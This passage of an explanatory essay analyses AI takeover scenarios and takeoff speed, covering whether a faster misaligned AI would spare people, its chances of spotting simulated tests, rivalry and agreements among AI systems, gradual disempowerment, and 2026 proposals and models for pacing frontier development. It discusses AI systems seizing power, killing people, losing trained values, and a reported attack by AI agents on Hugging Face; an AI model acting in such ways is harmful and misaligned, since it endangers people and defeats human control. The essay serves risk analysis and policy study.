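| AI's speed compared with hers | Energy the AI needs for the work | Share of her body's needs |
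|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 360,000 joules | 100% |
| 100 times | 36,000 joules | 10% |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.6 joules | 0.001% |

At a million times her speed, even spending a minute explaining the job to her would take the AI nearly two subjective years.

People would also own things an AI needed, such as land, power stations and chip factories, which it could buy or try to seize. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* cites a view common among social scientists, that war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade if they are well informed and can negotiate successfully. This is a good reason to expect AI to trade with people while the two sides have roughly equal power. A wide speed gap makes negotiation slower from the AI's point of view and reduces what it would lose in a war. If people needed a day to organise a defence, an AI a million times as fast would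 have about 2,700 subjective years to prepare its next move.

### Rivals and observers

Soares also argues that an AI might kill people because they could build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Christiano thinks a powerful AI could guard against this using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A wider speed gap makes guarding easier. If people needed a year to build a rival, an AI a million times as fast would have a million subjective years to notice.

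This motive for killing is therefore strongest when AI is only somewhat more powerful than people. Christiano thinks relatively weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover, because they couldn't otherwise be sure of winning or might need to carry out their threats. People could be in more danger from an AI they could still threaten than from one too powerful for them to threaten.

An AI's fear of other AIs might also protect people. If it destroyed its own creators, it could have trouble persuading other AIs to trust it. But the other AIs might not see people as partners, in which case they would learn as little about its reliability from how it treated people as from how it treated rocks.

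A fast AI might also expect to become the slower party itself once faster ones appeared, and so support a general rule that protected slower beings. One critic objects that people would then be only one of many outdated civilisations asking for an Earth of their own. This objection matters only if there are a great many. Giving a million civilisations each as much sunlight as Earth receives would take 0.045 percent of the Sun's output, but a billion would take 45 percent.

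An AI may also be unsure whether it has really won. Christiano suggests that people who keep control of their own AI in some other outcome could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has taken over, and reward it if it treats people well. If *p* is the chance that it is in such a test and *R* is the reward as a fraction of everything it values, sparing people is worthwhile when

*p* × *R* > *c*

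If the chance of being tested is one in ten thousand and the reward is one thousandth, the expected reward is one ten-millionth, which is 100 times a loss of one billionth from holding back.

Soares finds such hopes implausible. He argues that anyone able to run these simulations would have so many other uses for their resources that few would spend them on saving people. Aliens who did value people might also buy scans of their brains from the AI, which it could sell without leaving anyone alive.

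Thinking faster would remove only some of the AI's uncertainty. A fast AI could search its surroundings very thoroughly for signs of a test. But to find out whether anyone lives on a planet 10,000 light-years away, it would still have to use light that left there 10,000 years ago or wait for newer light. This reason to hold back could therefore remain even if the AI were far faster than people, but it's a weak basis for people's safety because nobody can say what *p* and *R* are.

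### Values that developers train in

If developers had successfully trained an AI to care about people, that concern should depend less on speed than any other reason to hold back. The AI would spare people because it cared about them, whether or not they could pay it, threaten it or answer quickly. It would also be willing to wait for them, at least if it valued letting them make their own decisions.

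But a fast AI has many more chances to lose these values. Suppose it keeps replacing itself with an improved version, and each replacement has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving its concern for people. The chance that this concern survives a year is 98.8 percent with monthly replacements, 69 percent with daily ones, and about 0.02 percent with hourly ones.

This calculation may be too pessimistic. An AI that cared about people would want its successors to care too, and might get better at ensuring this with each improvement. The chance of failure would then shrink with each version. The first few replacements would matter most, because the AI would then be least able to check its work.

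Soares thinks the considerate behaviour of today's language models is weak evidence that they care about people, because a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. Even if developers have given a model some concern for people, they can't yet tell by talking to it whether that concern would last.

### When there are many fast systems

An AI with no competitors loses little by sparing Earth, but one in a race can lose a lot by waiting. Suppose ten AI systems each control a tenth of all resources, and one stops expanding for four weeks to let people decide something. Its share shrinks because the other nine keep growing.

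| Time the others take to double | Share left to the system that waited |
|---|---|
| One year | 9.5% |
| Four weeks | 5.3% |
| One week | 0.7% |

If all ten had waited, each would still have a tenth. In the last row, the one that waits alone loses 93 percent of its share, even though all ten would lose almost nothing by waiting together.

Even if most fast systems are willing to wait for people, a single system that refuses could undo their restraint by outgrowing them. Suppose ten systems start with equal resources, and nine pause while the tenth doubles every week. After four weeks, the tenth has 64 percent of the total resources, and after eight weeks it has 97 percent.

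Developers may add to this pressure, because they want AI that keeps working on hard problems and so tend to select against systems whose goals are easily satisfied. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI escaped into the woods and ran quietly on one small solar panel, the company that built it would consider it a failure and build another.

Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Such systems might seize resources from people, or develop so fast that they wrecked the environment, because a few days' lead could win a war. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, since he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, competition would do less harm, but the outcome would depend on the winner's goals.

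Fast systems might be able to agree on limits much sooner than people could. At a million times human speed, they could fit 2,700 years of negotiation into a day. Each would have a reason to agree, because it could then keep its share without racing. Greenblatt lists failure to coordinate, impatience and irrational behaviour among the reasons why an AI's slight concern for people might not save them. He puts the combined chance of these failures at around 20 percent.

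An agreement also needs enforcement, which speed could make easier. A system that doubles every week gains about 10 percent on its rivals if it cheats for a day before they stop it, but only 0.007 percent if they stop it within a minute. The rivals would have to detect the cheating first. They might be able to check one another's software within a minute, but inspecting a distant mine or a hidden factory would take longer because machines would have to travel there.

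An agreement among fast systems wouldn't necessarily protect people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African representatives took part. Fast systems could similarly avoid a war by dividing Earth among themselves.

People would have a better chance if at least one of the systems cared about them. If sparing Earth meant giving up a billionth of all resources, a system with a tenth of the total could compensate the others with a hundred-millionth of its own share. Slight concern could therefore be enough if the systems could enforce an agreement and the others didn't want Earth for a purpose for which no compensation would be enough. In a race, even a system that cared much more might lose too much by waiting.

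## Is a slow takeoff safer?

A slower takeoff should be safer if change endangers people by outpacing them. But it also lasts longer, and people may be in danger throughout.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it builds up over time. A world with nuclear arsenals, for example, runs some chance of war every year. Step risk comes from making a particular transition and ends when the transition is over. Going faster doesn't reliably reduce it. Bostrom's example is a minefield, where running across twice as fast doesn't halve the risk.

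A takeoff probably involves both. People have to live with powerful AI they don't fully control, and developers keep building systems stronger than any they have tested. For a takeoff lasting *T* years, a simple formula is

total hazard = *hT* + *a*/*T*

Here *h* is the state risk per year, and *a* sets the size of the step risk, which is assumed to be smaller when the takeoff is longer. A total hazard of *H* gives a 1 − e^(−*H*) chance of catastrophe. The table uses invented values of 0.01 for *h* and 0.5 for *a*.

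| Length of takeoff | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 3 years | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 7 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 15 years | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 30 years | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 27% |

The total is lowest when *T* is the square root of *a*/*h*, or about seven years. Slowing down helps a great deal at first, but a thirty-year takeoff is twice as dangerous as a seven-year one. If living with half-controlled AI were four times as risky, the safest length would be three and a half years.

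The benefit of slowness comes entirely from the term *a*/*T*, and the definition of step risk doesn't guarantee that the risk falls with time. A slower takeoff is safer only if people use the extra time to find and avoid dangers.

### Learning between steps

Splitting a transition into smaller steps doesn't make it safer by itself. Suppose a single leap in AI carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If developers divide it into eight equally hazardous steps, each carries a chance of about 6 percent, and the total chance is still 40 percent. But if people learn enough from each step to make the next one a quarter less hazardous, the total falls to about 21 percent.

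Small steps make learning easier because each system behaves much like the one before it. A slow takeoff also gives outsiders time to act. Over ten years, regulators can inspect the leading projects and voters can replace a government that ignores the problem, whereas the outcome of a week-long takeoff depends on the judgement of whichever team is ahead. This is a strong case for a soft takeoff if early faults resemble later ones and somebody has the authority to act on them.

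People may still waste the extra time a slow takeoff gives them. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because the test set an obvious deadline for finding out. A slow takeoff may not have one. Each system is only a little riskier than the last, and every year without a disaster makes earlier warnings look exaggerated. By the time the danger is clear, hospitals and armies may depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

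### How a slow takeoff could end badly

In *AI safety as Grey Goo in disguise*, Alexey Turchin, who studies existential risks, argues that a hard takeoff could be less dangerous than a slow one. He reasons that an AI that rises slowly has to compete with people for a while, perhaps in a war. An AI that is vastly superior from the start would gain almost nothing from the atoms in human bodies, and might keep people alive to bargain with other AIs. He illustrates the difference by remarking that humans killed the Neanderthals but not the ants.

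A reply to the post points out that people have killed far more ants than Neanderthals. Ants survive because they compete with people for fewer resources than Neanderthals did. The reply describes a fast takeoff as slightly more worrying because it leaves less opportunity for compromise.

Turchin may be right that a weaker AI has more reason to fight, but his comparison leaves out the chance that people keep control, which could easily matter more. Suppose AI takes over in 60 percent of hard takeoffs and kills everyone in a quarter of those cases. Suppose it takes over in only 20 percent of soft takeoffs but kills everyone in half of those cases. The chance of extinction is then 15 percent in a hard takeoff and 10 percent in a soft one, even though an AI that takes over is twice as likely to kill everyone in the soft one.

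A soft takeoff could also give one group decisive power over everyone else, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 LessWrong post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. If a century of ordinary progress happens in five years, a project one year ahead has a lead worth 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the difference between the armies of 1925 and 1945. If the same progress takes fifty years, the lead is worth only two. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a takeoff lasting a few years is slow enough to be safe, though it gives no reason to prefer one lasting a few days.

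*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without a war or a single winner. It argues that economies, governments and cultures will serve human interests less as AI replaces the people they now depend on, and that decline in one worsens the others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens, so it may write rules that favour the companies, which then replace more workers.

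People could gradually lose most of their influence without any single year seeming alarming. If they hand over 5 percent of their remaining influence each year, they have 95 percent of their original influence after one year, 60 percent after ten and 21 percent after thirty. This can occur even if everyone understands what is happening, because each step may be a sensible choice for the firm or ministry that takes it.

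A slow takeoff gives people more time to object, but that time helps only while they still have enough influence for their objections to count. The institutions they set up beforehand may matter more than the pace. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government has stayed answerable to voters even though oil brings in a large part of its revenue. Many countries that had weaker institutions when they found oil have done worse.

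Another argument is that even a smooth takeoff in which the first AI systems treat people well would probably end badly unless someone built safeguards that never failed. Systems that care about little except expanding would gradually outgrow the rest. If half of all systems expand by 10 percent a year and the other half by 12, the slower half's share falls to 29 percent after 50 years and about 1 percent after 250. If AI systems expanded that much every month, the slower half's share would fall to about 1 percent in about 21 years.

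Preventing this would require an authority that could stop any dangerous system anywhere, indefinitely. Such an authority would itself be dangerous, since whoever ran it might be cruel or forbid changes that people would have welcomed. Those who would rather deal with problems as they arise point out that someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 could not have planned how to reach the present safely. Superintelligent systems might also agree among themselves to stop the competition.

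The argument does show that state risk can continue after the takeoff ends. A safeguard with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. But this is a problem for any takeoff, fast or slow, that leaves many AI systems competing.

### What a delay buys

Whether a slower takeoff is safer therefore depends on how much people learn in the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff that starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the modeled takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

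At each moment in the model,

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Step hazard here is the danger per unit of progress. If progress is half as fast, it takes twice as many months to cover the same ground, so the total step hazard doesn't change, while the state hazard has twice as long to build up. Only a rise in *S* can make the slower path safer.

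A slower takeoff is more dangerous if people learn nothing from the extra time. At full speed the total hazard is 1.39, half of it state hazard, and this already allows for the safety knowledge people gain during the 18 months. Suppose every stage took twice as long, but people knew no more about safety at each stage than they would have at full speed. The state hazard would double, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 88 percent.

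Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A twelve-month pause at the start then cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds only 0.02 to the hazard, because the first model in the takeoff isn't very dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls to 40 percent.

Gan chose the 8.3 percent to produce this fall from 75 to 40 percent, so the fall is an input to the model. The 75 and 40 percent figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. The group offers these figures and the 18 months "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

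In the model, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when AI is most capable and improving fastest. Gan's figures imply the following effects for a one-month pause with ordinary safety research, if development then continues as it would have without the pause.

| Pause begins | Later hazard removed | Hazard added while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Month 15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
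| Month 17 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

A pause in month 17 makes things worse because the most dangerous model so far stays in use for an extra month, and little hazard remains for the new knowledge to reduce.

The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that slowing down late matters most, because more capable AI could help with safety research. Both could be right. For the pause in month 17 to break even, safety research would have to be a little over three times as productive by then as Gan assumes. A company could also switch off its most dangerous model during the pause, which would remove much of the state hazard.

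Slowing down too early may also be wasteful. Dario Amodei, who opposed the calls for a pause in 2023, compares studying the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that current models are capable enough to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Gan's most cautious plan stops all work on capabilities for a year and puts all compute into safety. The company then follows its original path a year late. Because compute quadruples during that year, the company needs only an eighth of its compute to follow that path, instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed. Under this plan, customers get no service for two and a half years.

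The plan fails if safety research is much less productive than assumed. Gan wants to keep the total hazard below about 5 percent a month, and without any safety knowledge the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit. Even with all compute devoted to safety, reducing it to the limit would take at least 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months, so if research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

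The most important number, how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, is a guess because nobody has measured it. The 75 percent full-speed risk is also high. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the same twelve-month pause would cut it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 6 percentage points instead of 35.

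### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The same summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not propose a particular speed.

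The AI Futures Project responded within about a week with four ways the United States could do it alone.

| Option | Example | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the delay comes early |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training nine months ago | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
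| Limit on risk | Under 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

The group prefers the last option if governments can make it work, because it rewards companies for reducing danger and not just for going slowly. The group admits that the limit is enormously high. American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour.

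In his first essay, published in September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. METR was finding at the time that progress at his own company had roughly doubled.

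Amodei went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements (summarised in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and independent testers could block models that were too dangerous. Evaluators would have access similar to employees'. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model build its successor without human involvement. Regulators could stop the training of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

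Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also won't use a more capable model to make future ones more capable for 14 days after training it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue, and that Amodei may extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

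The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require or the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. Anthropic was already finishing a new model every month or two, and its researchers can keep using the previous one while they wait. The wait may still be useful practice for a longer one.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The blog also points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in a 26 October filing, and released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

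The embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection by confirming the dates, but they couldn't say whether six weeks was enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, a six-week delay would achieve very little.

### Rivals who keep going

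A company that slows down alone may fall behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model to three competing companies. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule set the share of compute they devote to capabilities at the level best for the group, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. When only one company adopts the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, so much of the benefit is lost.

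The common rule would have to be severe. Halving the share of compute for capability research delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months, because total compute keeps doubling every six months. By Gan's formula, stretching the takeoff to 69 months would require cutting the share from 50 percent to about 0.06 percent. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed does much less. If every company had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

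Countries face the same problem, which is one reason Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project answers that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) includes this effect in a model of two countries, where the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. This gives the leader a little room to slow down, but some ways of doing so backfire if the follower keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the danger to the world, because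 it slows the leader most at the end, when a follower that catches up would have a highly capable system. Making the leader do its research with older models has the same effect. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly.

If both countries pause, each can still cheat. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes can overtake the other. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to under six after a two-year pause. The agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

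The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. It also includes inspections of chips and data centres, which might make monitoring cheaper or stop compute from growing unseen. Gan's figure of 19 months depends on assumptions about costs and what each country has at stake, so it is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. Gan's three papers share one model and one set of starting numbers, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

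### What people lose by waiting

A slower takeoff also delays any benefits from AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, and a one-year delay postponed this by a full year. Then the delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of the eight billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.4 percentage points. The true number of deaths from delay is probably lower, since new treatments would still need slow trials and existing AI could go on helping with research in the meantime. But the calculation leaves out everything AI might do apart from preventing deaths.

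Suppose a full-speed takeoff carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that losing control kills everyone half the time. The chance of extinction is then 5 percent, and a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least about 8 percent of that risk. At the rate Gan assumes, safety research would remove that much in a month. At a twentieth of that rate, a year wouldn't be enough.
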